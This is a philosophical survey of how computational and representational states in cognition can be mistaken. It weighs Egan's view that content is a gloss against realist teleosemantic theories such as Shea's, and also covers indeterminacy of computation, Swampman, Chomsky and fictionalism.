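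In Tucker's own account, what a system actually computes depends only on its internal causal organization, which is why Tucker calls the account individualist. What it should compute depends at least partly on things outside it, such as its evolutionary history, a designer's intentions or the larger system it belongs to. This makes the quus problem much less serious. The injured reaching mechanism computes "subtract, then add (5, 0)" perfectly, which is wrong because it should be computing subtraction.

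The account has a drawback, which Tucker acknowledges. If internal organization is enough for computing, solar systems probably compute something. For readers who can't accept this, Tucker sketches a variant in which a system computes only if computing is one of its teleological functions, although its internal organization still determines *which* mathematical function it computes.

Tucker also assumes, for simplicity, that a system always does what it is disposed to do when it receives the relevant input. This sets aside cases in which a mechanism keeps an ability but something interferes with its use. The account therefore fits lasting injury better than drunkenness. Egan's notion of competence fits drunkenness better, since we don't usually think that people lose the ability to reach for things when they get drunk and regain it when they sober up.

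Dewhurst accepts most of the same facts but denies that any of them amounts to miscomputation. Suppose a logic gate should compute AND, giving "true" only if both inputs are true, but a change in its sensitivity to voltage makes it compute OR, giving "true" if at least one input is true. Dewhurst agrees that the gate has malfunctioned, but holds that to compute is just to follow the rule embodied in a system's physical structure, and the gate follows its new rule without error. Dewhurst attributes other supposed miscomputations to mistakes by designers, programmers or users.

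Dewhurst allows that the kind of mismatch Tucker describes explains what people usually *call* miscomputation, so their disagreement is partly about a word. The disagreement still matters for Egan's example. If Dewhurst is right, the drinker's hand overshoots because of a physical breakdown, and the word "miscalculated" adds only a comparison with what the mechanism used to do.

The difference between a fault in the computation and a failure of fit is also useful in psychiatry. Colombo (2018), in *Miscomputation in Computational Psychiatry*, argues that psychiatrists need a notion of miscomputation that takes account of what a system's states mean in its dealings with the environment, which purely mechanistic accounts leave out. Dewhurst would rather describe many psychiatric cases without appealing to miscomputation, and borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Garson. A child in an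 abusive home becomes aggressive as a way of coping, and later, in a safer place, is diagnosed with conduct disorder. The child's brain may be working properly in surroundings it didn't develop for. If so, the child is more like the person in prism glasses than like the drinker.

### A dilemma for accounts that rely on norms

In *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, Fresco and Shagrir (2026) argue that explaining computation in terms of norms makes it hard to leave room for miscomputation. If the injured mechanism's norm is to compute subtraction, then it fails to comply and so doesn't compute at all. If its norm is only to compute some mathematical function, then it complies by computing "subtract, then add (5, 0)", and so it computes without making a mistake.

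The dilemma is serious if a single norm must both make the system a computer and set the standard for its answers. Tucker's main account seems to avoid the dilemma because it doesn't require a norm to make the system a computer. A defender of the variant can also avoid it by replying that the injured mechanism complies with a general norm, to compute something, while violating a specific one, to compute subtraction. But the defender would have to explain why the mechanism has both norms, and why violating the specific one doesn't stop it from computing.

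Egan's position is less clear. The drinker's mechanism isn't computing subtraction on that occasion, by Egan's own definition, but we can still say that it has failed to exercise a competence it has. We usually think of a person who adds up a bill wrongly in this way, without feeling obliged to name another operation they performed correctly. This reply is less convincing for a permanent injury, because once the competence is gone, Egan needs either a teleological norm or a comparison with the past to explain why the mechanism is still supposed to subtract.

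### Presidents and truth values

So far we have assumed that the states of the reaching system stand for particular vectors. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin argues that nothing determines which vectors they stand for, and that mathematical content therefore has the same weakness that led Egan to demote cognitive content to a gloss. The objection is more damaging here because mathematical content belongs to the theory proper.

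Facchin imagines a device that adds whole numbers from 1 to 9. We could just as well take its inputs to stand for the first nine presidents of the United States, and its outputs for the second to the eighteenth. Instead of adding 7 and 9 to get 16, the device would then combine Jackson and Harrison to get Lincoln. Its states and transitions are the same under both interpretations. Facchin sees no principled way to choose between them, and concludes that these states lack the determinate content they would need to misrepresent.

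In a passage that Shagrir quotes from the 2025 book, Egan sets aside interpretations like this because they explain nothing. Mathematical content serves to characterize the causal organization behind an ability, and the order of the presidents doesn't help with that, except as a roundabout way of counting.

It is harder to set aside an alternative that is just as simple as the original. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with these voltages:

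| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.7 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 0.2–0.7 V |
| 0.2–0.7 V | 1.0–1.5 V | 0.2–0.7 V |
| 1.0–1.5 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 0.2–0.7 V |
| 1.0–1.5 V | 1.0–1.5 V | 1.0–1.5 V |

This is an AND gate if the high range stands for "true" and an OR gate if the low range does. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, hold that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about which mathematical function the system is computing.

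Facchin points out that looking at the circuit that contains the gate doesn't settle the question, because the same choice arises for the whole circuit. Suppose we feed the gate's output into an inverter, which turns high into low and low into high. The pair computes "not both" if high stands for "true", and "neither" if low does. The inverter alone computes negation on either reading, but nothing determines which of its two voltages means "true".

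### Egan's reply about the gate

Shagrir held that what the voltages represent determines whether the gate controlling an arm computes OR or AND. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* (2026), Egan responds that the wiring makes the difference. In one arrangement, pressure on a sensor sends the gate a high voltage, and pressure on either sensor is enough to move the arm. In the other, pressure sends a low voltage, and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sensors. The gate's response to a given pair of voltages is a fact about its internal organization, and the effect of pressure on those voltages is a causal fact about its surroundings. Egan concludes that once we have specified how the gate behaves under different voltages, its computational description has no indeterminacy that facts about representation are needed to resolve.

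This seems right about the arm. Someone who knew all the voltages and wiring could predict every movement without deciding what anything represents. But that person wouldn't need to decide between OR and AND either. Shagrir had warned that if computational theories don't distinguish the two, mathematical content can't be part of the theory proper and is also a gloss.

Egan may accept some of this. In the precis of the book, Egan says that describing a system's states as representing numbers or vectors "has a pragmatic rationale, as does all content attribution". Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content should be called content at all, since it amounts to a mapping between a mathematical description and a system's physical states. If it is only a mapping, Egan can't rely on mathematical *content* to explain why the drinker's subtraction is wrong.

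### Swapping labels leaves a fault in place

A system can still miscompute when it is indeterminate which function it computes. Suppose that the gate in the table receives 0.3 volts and 1.2 volts and, because of a fault, outputs 1.2 volts instead of a low voltage. If high stands for "true", an AND gate has received "false" and "true" and has output "true", which is wrong. If low stands for "true", an OR gate has received "true" and "false" and has output "false", which is also wrong.

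The adding device's error also remains when its numbers are relabelled as presidents. If the device goes from 7 and 9 to 17, then under the new labels it goes from Jackson and Harrison to Andrew Johnson when it should go to Lincoln. Relabelling changes the names in both the step the device took and the step it should have taken, so if the steps differed before, they still do.

So Facchin goes too far in concluding that error is impossible here. The gate's output is wrong on both available interpretations, just as the state is wrong about a rat whether it means *cat* or *domestic cat*. We don't have to choose an interpretation to know that the output is wrong.

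This depends on relabelling the standard as well as the device. Suppose the blueprint specifies "AND", and someone relabels low voltage as "true" without changing the blueprint. A gate with no physical fault would then give the wrong output in two of the four rows. We can avoid this by stating the standard in terms of the vehicles themselves, for example that the gate should output a low voltage when given one low and one high. Tucker points out that we can always state a device's norms in such internal terms, even though something outside the device makes them its norms.

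If so, Egan was wrong to say that correctness comes in only with the mapping to a mathematical function. But the mapping does let us predict how far the hand will miss. On the usual interpretation, the drinker's system computes a difference that is 5 too large, and the hand misses by 5 centimetres. Facchin notes that the larger the computed vector, the worse the overshoot, and that if the vector is too small the hand falls short. If we instead assigned vectors to the vehicles at random, never using the same vector twice, the faulty step would still be faulty, but we could no longer use the size of the numerical error to predict the size of the miss. This is a good reason to prefer the usual interpretation, and it is the kind of explanatory reason Egan has in mind.

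### Regrouping the vehicles can remove a fault

Shagrir notes that the realization function is also indeterminate, because we can group the same physical states into vehicles in different ways. Changing the groups affects error more than changing the labels.

Suppose a worn component makes the gate in the table output 0.8 volts when one input is low and the other is high. On the original grouping, 0.8 volts is neither low nor high, so the gate has not produced a valid output. The same 0.8 volts is the correct output if we count everything below 0.9 volts as low, and the wrong output if we count everything above 0.75 volts as high.

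Tucker gives an example in which the way we group voltages can hide a defect. A certain kind of device should treat voltages up to 3 volts as 0 and voltages above 5 volts as 1, and it should output 0 when it receives two 1s. A damaged device treats all voltages up to 6 volts the same way. Given two inputs of 6 volts, it outputs 3 volts. If we group voltages as a healthy device would, this is a step from two 1s to 0, which is correct. If we group them as the damaged device does, it is a step from two 0s to 0. Tucker prefers the second description because it shows that the device can't distinguish 6 volts from 3.

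Regrouping can also move a fault from one part of a system to another. Suppose the hand lands 5 centimetres too far to the right, and a certain pattern of firing occurred between the subtraction and the conversion into joint angles. If this pattern belongs with those that realize the vehicle for (25, 30), only the subtraction went wrong. If it belongs with those for (20, 30), only the conversion did.

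We still can't group physical states however we like. As Fresco and colleagues point out, a description of a system's physical inputs and outputs is a scientific hypothesis and has to meet the usual standards. If the next gate in the circuit responds to 0.8 volts just as it does to 0.5 volts, we have good reason to count 0.8 as low. Similarly, a neuroscientist could look at what the pattern of firing leads to on other occasions. If it usually comes before movements of (25, 30), the subtraction probably went wrong. But this method works only if we compare the faulty reach with occasions when the rest of the system was working normally, so deciding which vehicle occurred may already require some view about what is normal.

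### Is the standard part of the theory, and is it free of interests?

In the 2017 paper, Egan makes correctness part of the explanation, writing that models of this kind are "not only abstract, but they are also normative". The theory proper would then allow for mistakes in subtraction but not mistakes about cups.

We can make two separate claims about the drinker. The first is that the same inputs led to a different vehicle than they do when the person is sober. This is a causal fact, and it belongs in the theory proper whatever we think about mathematical content. The second is that the sober transition is the *correct* one. Egan can offer no further causal fact to support this claim, only the ability that the theorist wants to explain.

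A pharmacologist might want to explain something else, such as how a given dose of alcohol shifts a person's reach. The natural mathematical function for this purpose subtracts and then adds an amount that increases with the dose. The drinker's reach is what the pharmacologist would predict, so it is not a mistake relative to that function. The pharmacologist and the vision scientist can agree about every transition in the drinker's brain.

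So if the standard comes from the ability under study, it still depends somewhat on interests, though less than misrepresentation does. Even with the task held fixed, whether Visua's state was mistaken depended on the choice between "edge" and "edgedow". But once we know that the drinker's task is to get hold of the cup, and have settled how to group the physical states, changing the labels won't make the drinker's subtraction correct.

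Some philosophers want to remove the remaining dependence on the theorist's interests. Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, criticizes the view that what a system computes depends partly on explanatory perspectives, arguing that each version either turns into an existing account without perspectives or gives an implausible picture of physical computation. The obvious replacement for those interests is teleological function. If evolution or learning has given people a mechanism for subtracting, then the drinker subtracts wrongly whatever the pharmacologist wants to know, and so does the person who has never reached accurately.

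Egan could adopt this answer and still hold that cognitive content is a gloss, but the theory proper would then have to include facts about what a mechanism is for. Egan would need a reason to use these facts to explain why a subtraction is wrong but not to explain why a state misrepresents a cup.

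## Realist accounts: error fixed by causes and history, whoever is explaining

Realists about content hope to explain error in brain states much as we explain malfunction in hearts. The function of a heart is to pump blood, and some hearts pumped it badly long before anyone studied them. Similarly, if evolution or learning has given a brain state the teleological function of indicating where a cup is, the state is wrong when the cup is somewhere else, whatever a vision scientist or a pharmacologist wants to know.

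Philosophers call such theories *teleosemantic*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* credits Ruth Millikan with the first full version, in 1984. On these theories, a state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition it has the function of indicating. The fuel gauge on a tank full of water is wrong in this way.

The main theorists disagree about where the function comes from. Fred Dretske appealed to learning. If a state in an animal's brain indicates that a peanut is on the left, and rewards gradually give that state control over reaching left, the state acquires the function of indicating a peanut on the left. It is then wrong if it occurs when the peanut is on the right. Millikan looks at how ancestors used a state, and takes its content to be the condition that explains how the resulting behaviour helped them survive and reproduce. Karen Neander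 looks instead at what the animal's detectors evolved to respond to, and so finds fewer errors. When a shadow sets off Marr's filter, the filter is responding to the sort of change in intensity it normally responds to, so Neander would probably find no mistake. Millikan could find one if such states were useful in the past because they coincided with the boundaries of objects.

Neander also argued that cognitive science already relies on teleological functions, since physiology does and the brain's functions include cognitive ones. Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, disagreed, accepting that the filter probably evolved to detect edges but pointing out that scientists must work out what a cell responds to before they can say what it was selected for. By then they have explained how the animal recognizes its prey, and the history adds nothing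 to that explanation. Egan also denies that history sets the standard for correct computation, so on this view evolution doesn't determine whether the drinker subtracted correctly.

Realists needn't worry if scientists rarely mention history. People could tell water from other liquids before they knew what it was made of. Similarly, scientists might identify what a state represents without knowing what makes it represent that. But realists still have to explain how history determines one content rather than another.

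### Shea's task functions

The most detailed account for present purposes is Nicholas Shea's. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, restricts it to subpersonal states, such as those that guide reaching without our being aware of them, and leaves beliefs and desires aside. Shea starts with what a system does and asks which of its effects count as successes. These are its *task functions*, and they have to be both robust and stabilized:

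- An outcome is *robust* if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
- An outcome is *stabilized* if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. This can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback (which might include training a neural network), or because the outcome has helped an organism stay alive.

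Deliberate design can take the place of stabilization, but Shea sets it aside here because it depends on what a designer has in mind.

Shea illustrates this with a simple device that moves along a track. One register, r, varies with the device's position, and another, t, holds a target. The device computes the difference

δ = t − r

and drives towards the target until δ is zero. Suppose there is a charging point at 50 centimetres, and t changes at random until the device happens to recharge, after which t stays at 50. Reaching the charger is now a task function. If noise later makes r read 10 too high, the device stops when r is 50, which is 40 centimetres along the track. It has failed to reach the charger because r misrepresented its position.

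Robustness alone wouldn't make stopping at 40 a failure, because the noisy device stops there wherever it starts, as robustly as it used to stop at 50. The difference is that stopping at 50 recharged the device, which is why t has the value it does.

Shea then needs a rule for content. An internal state R carries information about a condition C if C is more or less likely given R than it is otherwise:

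P(C | R) ≠ P(C)

This requirement is very weak, because any state meets it for a great many conditions. On Shea's rule, a state represents the condition that figures directly in a causal explanation of how the system came to produce its task functions, or how it produces them robustly. A condition doesn't qualify if it helps to explain these things only because it correlates with something else.

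### The rat at location L

In *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, Shea applies the rule to a rat in a maze. The rat is at a location L and has seen where some food is. It works out an efficient route and finds the food, which reinforces both the computation and the behaviour. While the rat was at L, a *place cell* was firing in its hippocampus. Cells of this kind tend to fire when an animal is in a particular place. Shea supposes that this one correlates with three conditions:

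- The rat is at L.
- There is a little black dot on the floor where the rat is.
- Certain visible features surround the rat, at certain angles to one another.

Only the first explains why the behaviour was reinforced. Suppose the rat can run in a straight line, L is at (0, 0) in metres and the food is at (3, 4). The rat runs 3 metres east and 4 metres north and finds the food. If it made the same run from a place M at (2, 0), it would end up at (5, 4), 2 metres from the food. Wiping away the dot at L wouldn't change where the run ends, and painting a dot at M wouldn't help a rat that started there. The dot could help explain the rat's success only if we added that a rat standing by the dot is usually at L.

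The visible features are a harder case because they may well have made the cell fire. If so, they helped to cause the run and therefore the reward. Shea answers that the test concerns what made the behaviour succeed, not how a state comes to correlate with things in the world. The visible features help to explain why the cell fires at L, but once the rat has set off, its starting place determines whether it reaches the food.

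We can now work out when the cell misrepresents. In each row below, the cell fires and the rat makes the same run.

| Situation | Is the rat at L? | Is the cell right? | Does the rat find food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At L, with everything as usual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At L, after someone has wiped away the dot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At M, where someone has copied the dot and the visible features | No | No | No |
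| At M, with the same copies, but someone has also moved the food to (5, 4) | No | No | Yes, by luck |
| At L, after someone has removed the food | Yes | Yes | No |

If the cell meant that there was a dot, it would be wrong in the second row and right in the third. On Shea's theory, the history of reinforcement rules out that meaning, and would even if nobody had ever studied the rat. The last two rows show that error is not the same as failure, since an animal can misrepresent and succeed by luck, or represent everything correctly and still get no food.

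The rule also gives a realist a reason to prefer *edge* to *edgedow*. People on Earth have found cups and avoided walls because objects had boundaries where Visua placed them. The presence of an edgedow would explain their success only if we added that edgedows on Earth are usually edges. So when a shadow sets off Visua, the state is wrong whichever edition of the textbook is in print. A newcomer to the Ames room is also mistaken on the first day, because their visual habits stabilized in ordinary rooms. Shea can't say exactly when this changes, since stabilization comes in degrees, but the change depends on what the newcomer has learned to do rather than on what a theorist finds useful.

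### Are there too many causes to choose from?

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that Shea's rule depends on an unstated choice by the theorist. Egan makes the point about the cells a frog uses to catch flies, but it applies equally to the rat. The cell's links to the location, the dot and the visible features are all objective, and the rat exploits all of them. Once we have described the task as getting food, an explanation that mentions L is simpler and more transparent. But a preference for transparent explanations is a fact about theorists, so a naturalistic theory can't use it to fix content. Shea invited this objection by calling indirect explanations "opaque".

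Shea replies that how hard something is to explain can correlate with a fact without determining it. Longer texts tend to be harder to explain, but their length depends on their word count. An object's volume may correlate with its mass, but only the mass moves a scale. Even if causal relations in biology depend on the observer, content is no more observer-dependent than anything else in the special sciences.

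Shea has a better argument than Egan about the dot. The rival explanations Egan lists concern what makes a cell fire. Several conditions may well be equally good explanations of that, but they aren't equally good explanations of why the behaviour was rewarding.

A more difficult rival is the content *somewhere from which this run leads to food*. It seems to explain the reward even more directly than *at L* does, since being at L led the rat to food only because the food was 3 metres east and 4 metres north of L. Shea can answer that we have to assign contents to all the states in the computation together. In the device on the track, r stands for position, t for the charger's location and δ for the distance between them. If all three stood for distance to the charger, the subtraction would make no sense. Similarly, the place cell stands for the rat's position, and other states stand for the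 position of the food.

Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains. The register t might stand for the location of a charger or of a place worth reaching, and nothing in the device's history determines which. This indeterminacy is harmless when both contents are false.

A greater difficulty is that different kinds of history can conflict. Shea mentions rats that learn to press a lever that stimulates their brains' reward centres. Pressing it is a task function because of what the rats have learned, though it does nothing for their survival or reproduction. Suppose a rat learns to run to sweet pellets with no food value, and one of its states occurs whenever it finds a pellet. The state might mean *something sweet* and be accurate if learning sets the standard, or mean *something nutritious* and be wrong if evolution does. Shea can say that both standards are real and that the state meets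 only one. But if someone asks whether the rat has made a mistake, we still have to know which standard they have in mind.

### Which outcomes count as successes?

Egan's second objection is that content adds nothing to the explanation. Shea holds that talk of representation captures patterns we would miss if we described each sensory input and each movement separately. The rat can recognize L from many angles and reach the food by many routes. Egan agrees there is a pattern, but thinks we can describe it by saying that the cell correlates with L and helps to guide the rat. In her view, it is convenient to add that the cell *represents* L, but we don't need to do so to explain the rat's success.

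Shea replies that correlations can help to explain how an animal reliably brings about an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. Suppose the rat's daily run also wears a track in the sawdust. The rat makes the track as reliably as it reaches the food, and the same correlations explain both, but only reaching the food reinforced the run. In a later exchange with the philosopher Robert Rupert and others, Shea treats which behaviours count as successes as a question for theorists of content, and not one on which cognitive scientists are the authorities.

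Egan could answer by appealing to the task. We set out to explain how the rat finds food, so finding food is the success and the track in the sawdust is a side effect. This standard needs neither history nor content. But as with the pharmacologist and the drinker, it depends on who chose the task, and someone studying how animals make trails could count the track as the success. So Egan's answer gives scientists a way to pick out successes, but it doesn't give Shea a difference between success and failure that exists before anyone chooses a task, which he is asking for. Egan would probably deny that science needs such a difference.

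But Shea's reply doesn't show that we need the word "represents". Reinforcement and natural selection are causal processes, so Egan could add facts about them to the correlations and explain the rat's failure at M without mentioning content. Shea anticipates this and says that anyone who accepts all those facts is only disputing a label, but Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal.

The question of error depends little on who is right about the label. If the rat's history singles out being at L, and the cell fires when the rat is at M, there is a mismatch that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. It would be odd to accept this and still hold that error belongs only to an informal gloss. Egan's case therefore depends on the first objection, that history doesn't single out one condition without a theorist's input.

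### Mistakes that pay

Even if content depends on what has been beneficial, a beneficial state can be wrong, because animals often do well with strategies that produce many mistakes. Suppose an animal flees whenever it hears a rustle, and a predator causes 5 rustles in every 100. Fleeing uses 1 unit of energy, and staying put when there is a predator does harm equivalent to losing 100 units. Staying put would lose the animal 5 units per rustle on average, so it does better to flee every time. Ninety-five of every hundred alarms are false, although nothing in the animal is malfunctioning. Shea's theory allows for this, because only the five rustles caused by predators explain why fleeing was worthwhile.

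Christopher Peacocke raised a more awkward case, in which an animal takes a predator 30 feet away to be only 20 feet away, so it runs faster and is more likely to survive. If running at that speed was beneficial because the predator was at 30 feet, then on both Millikan's theory and Shea's the state means *30 feet*, and the animal has the distance right. Shea accepts this for a state with only one use. If the animal also used the state to aim stones, and they landed at 20 feet, the second use could give the state a different content.

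This seems reasonable. A watch that runs ten minutes fast is wrong even if it helps its owner catch trains, but that is because other people use watches to tell the time. If people had only ever used watches to decide when to leave for the station, it would be less clear that this one was wrong.

### Matthen's sphere

Mohan Matthen argues for realism from how people respond to what they see. *Representationalism Defended* uses an image that looks like a photograph of a sphere but could be a lighting effect. The visual system does the same thing in both cases, so an analysis of how it works applies to both. Yet if the system represents the lighting effect as a sphere, it misrepresents it. Matthen calls this the problem of error, and concludes that an account of a system's inner workings can't be an account of its cognitive content.

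Egan would agree so far, since this is what happens with the cup and the shadow. She and Matthen disagree about what has to be added. Matthen adds the way people respond to the thing they see. They cup their hands to pick it up, and they expect it to roll if they see it on a slope. If children everywhere developed these responses even with little experience of spheres, we could conclude that people are innately disposed to treat things that look like this as spheres. The gloss would then describe something in the visual system, not merely a theorist's way of talking about it.

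People cup their hands for the lighting effect too, so that behavior doesn't settle the matter. Matthen's point about expectations is stronger. People have learned that spheres roll, not that things that *look* like spheres roll, and they can tell the difference by touch. So if someone expects the thing to roll, the natural explanation is that they took it to be a sphere. They would also drop that expectation on touching it, so the standard of correctness comes from the person who made the mistake. But this standard applies only to creatures that can check what they see, and it is hard to apply to an early visual filter, which receives no corrective information about the shadow.

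Egan's published reply is to a separate paper of Matthen's and doesn't discuss the sphere, but two of its points bear on the argument. Matthen compares mathematical and cognitive content to biological explanations of how a bird migrates and why migration evolved. Egan replies that a computational theory needn't explain why a creature has a given system, and that such explanations don't generally require representation. Biologists can explain why some animals have compound eyes without appealing to representation. Egan also suspects that Matthen wants theories of vision to use contents continuous with those of conscious experience, whereas Egan thinks the sciences of the mind must eventually explain experience. This is a fair answer about the filter, but it leaves open whether the *person* who expects the thing to roll is mistaken only relative to a gloss.

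Tyler Burge defends a form of realism that doesn't reduce representation to causes or history. As Shea describes the view in Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), perceptual states have accuracy conditions by their nature, and the science of perception already relies on these conditions. Because the science is successful, Burge thinks they need no further support. A perceptual system shows *constancy*, for example, when it represents a cup as the same size at different distances, and Burge thinks we can't explain what constancy is without mentioning accuracy. Burge also argues that accuracy is not the same as benefit, since misrepresenting something needn't harm an animal. Shea accepts that success in science is good evidence that there are representations, but thinks we can say more about what makes a state a representation. Egan would dispute that the science relies on accuracy conditions,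 because on Egan's view it could drop talk of accuracy without losing any of its explanations.

### A duplicate without a history

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks and talks just as Davidson does, but has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If content depends on history, none of Swampman's states have content at first, so none can be wrong.

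Shea accepts a limited version of this. His theory covers only subpersonal states, so Swampman's conscious thoughts may have content from the start for some other reason. The subpersonal states would soon acquire content too, because recent learning and survival count as history. They would never acquire it on a theory that relied only on evolution.

Shea also argues that the result is correct. Suppose two monkeys have just come out of a swamp. One reaches for grapes and gets them, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. Shea thinks that at first neither is really getting it right or wrong. Once the first monkey has eaten a few grapes, its reaching has helped to keep it alive, so a later miss would be a failure. The second monkey's reaching has done nothing for it, so its continued misses would not be mistakes. Egan's account has much the same result for a permanent resident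 of the Ames room who never gets around successfully. On Shea's view, however, a person born with a reach that is always 5 centimetres out does make mistakes, because the mechanism comes from ancestors who could reach accurately.

Millikan is more dismissive, arguing that we can't learn from Swampman what representation requires. On her view, scientific kinds are groups whose members are alike for a reason, and Swampman resembles us only by accident. Swampman is therefore no more an example of a creature with representations than of *Homo sapiens*.

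Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, accepts this but thinks we can still use Swampman to test whether representational explanations depend on selection history. Neuroscientists sometimes find that an animal can still do a task after losing part of its brain, and infer that it wasn't using that part, provided nothing else has taken over. Richmond similarly removes selection history from an explanation to see whether the explanation still works. Suppose one laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Both could build equally good models of how their subject remembers things and finds its way around, so representational explanations don't seem to depend on history. If someone objects that Swampman has acquired a little history since the lightning struck, we can suppose that the laboratory studies him sooner. The philosopher Rosa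 Cao likewise notes that neuroscientists posit representations without mentioning evolution, and proposes a notion of function that doesn't depend on the past.

Richmond's argument works well against the idea that we need history to explain how Swampman reaches for things, but it is less clear that it works for mistakes. If a laboratory received a duplicate who always reached 15 degrees to the right, the researchers would probably report a defect, on the assumption that the duplicate had a normal human past. If they learned that it had no such past, they could still predict every reach, but they might reasonably wonder what the defect was a departure from.

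Defining success by future benefits instead of history isn't easy either. On this view, a reach is successful if it is likely to help Swampman survive. Shea objects that almost anything might help in some circumstances, and that a future benefit can't explain why a creature behaves as it does now.

The hardest case for a historical account is therefore a duplicate whose mechanisms work normally. Suppose Davidson and a newly formed Swampman both put on prism glasses, reach for a cup and miss it by 5 centimetres. Egan can say that both visual systems misrepresented the cup's location, since they have the same competence and a theorist could set them the same task. On Shea's theory, only Davidson's visual system misrepresented it.

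## Views on which error belongs only to our descriptions

Egan and the realists disagree about what makes it true that Davidson's visual system misrepresented the cup, but both find it useful to say that it did. The linguist Noam Chomsky would leave such claims out of the science of mind. Fictionalists would keep them as a pretence, and radical enactivists think simple creatures have no inner states that could be false. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff extends the doubt to the mathematics, which Egan keeps in the theory proper.

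### Chomsky and the flashed cube

Suppose a vision scientist shows someone a rapid series of images, and the person sees a solid cube turning. The next day the scientist brings in a real rotating cube, and the person sees the same thing. We would ordinarily say the person misperceived on the first day and perceived correctly on the second.

Chomsky argues that the theory of vision draws no such distinction. Marr described vision as a "mapping from one representation to another", and in a 1995 paper that Egan discusses, Chomsky denies that "representation" here means a representation *of* anything. Marr's theory specifies which internal structures follow which patterns of light. The same structure can result from the flashes, the cube or some other stimulation of the retina. The theory does not identify any one of these causes as what the structure is about, so the structure cannot be wrong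 about anything.

Egan traces this use of the word to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A picture of a unicorn can't be related to a unicorn, because there aren't any, so "unicorn-picture" is best understood as naming a kind of picture. Similarly, "edge-representation" would name a kind of internal structure, which scientists classify by its role in processing. The structure isn't mistaken when there is no edge, just as the picture isn't mistaken even though there are no unicorns.

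Chomsky objects to the notion of "solving a problem" for the same reason he objects to "error" and "misperception". A system can solve a problem only if some outcomes count as solutions, and he thinks we decide which ones do according to our parochial interests. He assigns such notions to *ethnoscience*, the study of how people ordinarily make sense of the world. An ethnoscientist could investigate when people say that someone has misperceived something, but a vision scientist would not use the notion of misperception to explain what that person saw.

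Egan agrees that error is not part of the theory proper, but thinks Chomsky rejects too much. If a representation is any state that mediates between input and behaviour, far too many states qualify. Blood sugar mediates between a person's lunch and how well they concentrate, but it doesn't represent the lunch. Egan also argues that Chomsky needs the idea of getting things right, because his linguistics is meant to explain a *competence*, and that word, like "capacity", implies a standard.

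Chomsky could answer that scientists needn't describe what they want to explain in this way. When two lamps flash alternately, people see one light moving back and forth if the gap between flashes is short enough, and two lights if it is longer. A scientist can measure the gap at which this changes, and try to explain it, without calling the movement a mistake. Much of perceptual psychology deals with unusual displays like this, and Chomsky points out that the same theory must cover both them and ordinary cases.

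Marr's question about how people see what is where presupposes that they succeed, though some other questions about vision don't. To answer it, a theorist has to explain why the usual processes work so well in ordinary surroundings. Chomsky could accept all the facts in that explanation and still decline to call the outcome a success. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which questions science should take up. Egan sees no reason why science shouldn't explain the features of our experience that interest us, even if it finds that they "do not go very deep".

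### Mistakes in a useful fiction

Fictionalists want to keep talking about mistakes without believing that they exist. Drayson (2021) explains in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states* that fictionalists take some talk that appears to state facts to be a form of pretence, which doesn't commit us to the existence of what we mention. For example, a tour guide can say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without believing that Holmes existed.

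On a fictionalist view of neuroscience, someone who says "the cell mistook a shadow for an edge" is speaking as if cells reported on the scene. Within this pretence, the remark is correct if a shadow made the cell fire and incorrect if the edge of a cup did. On this view, there is no mistake outside the pretence, because the cell only fires in response to light and shadow.

Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, explains the appeal of fictionalism. It promises to avoid the hard problem of explaining representation in natural terms without giving up a useful way of talking. But Sprevak objects that fictionalism doesn't ultimately avoid the hard problem, and that fictional representations can't play the explanatory role that cognitive science requires.

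The edgedow suggests one way the hard problem might return. Conan Doyle decided where Holmes lives, but no author has decided whether the cell represents edges or edgedows. If some natural relation settles this, the fictionalist must identify that relation. If the theorist's purposes settle it, the fictionalist has adopted much of Egan's account.

The explanatory objection is that a representation that doesn't exist can't make someone reach for a cup that isn't there, just as Sherlock Holmes can't solve a real murder. Downey (2018), in *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, begins to answer this objection for predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts when the prediction is off. Downey describes the theory's five key posits without mentioning representation, and treats the remaining talk of representations as a fiction.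 On this view, scientists may need the fiction to understand the brain, even though the brain contains no representations.

The "prediction error" in such theories is a difference between two quantities, not a misrepresentation. If the brain predicts a signal of 10 and receives 14, the prediction error is 4. Chomsky need not object to error in this sense.

A fictionalist about representation in brain cells can say that the person on the dim staircase really did mistake a shadow for a step, and that only the cell's "mistake" is pretence. In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon goes further and defends the view that the mind, understood as an inner world of representations, is itself a useful fiction. Critics object that pretending is something minds do, so one can't state the view without assuming what it denies. They call this problem "cognitive collapse", and Toon argues that fictionalists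 can avoid it.

### What Egan keeps

Egan denies that her view is a form of fictionalism, although it confines talk of edges and mistakes to a gloss. She rejects the label because vehicles play causal roles, which fictional objects can't do. The structure that theorists gloss as *edge* exists, and it affects what the person does whether or not anyone interprets it.

However, a fictionalist can accept that the structure exists. Orlandi compares fictionalism to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets, which someone can do while believing in the particles. Egan and the fictionalist disagree about whether the structure is a *representation*. Egan thinks it is, because it plays a part in the ability under study and theorists have assigned it a content. The fictionalist thinks we only pretend that it is.

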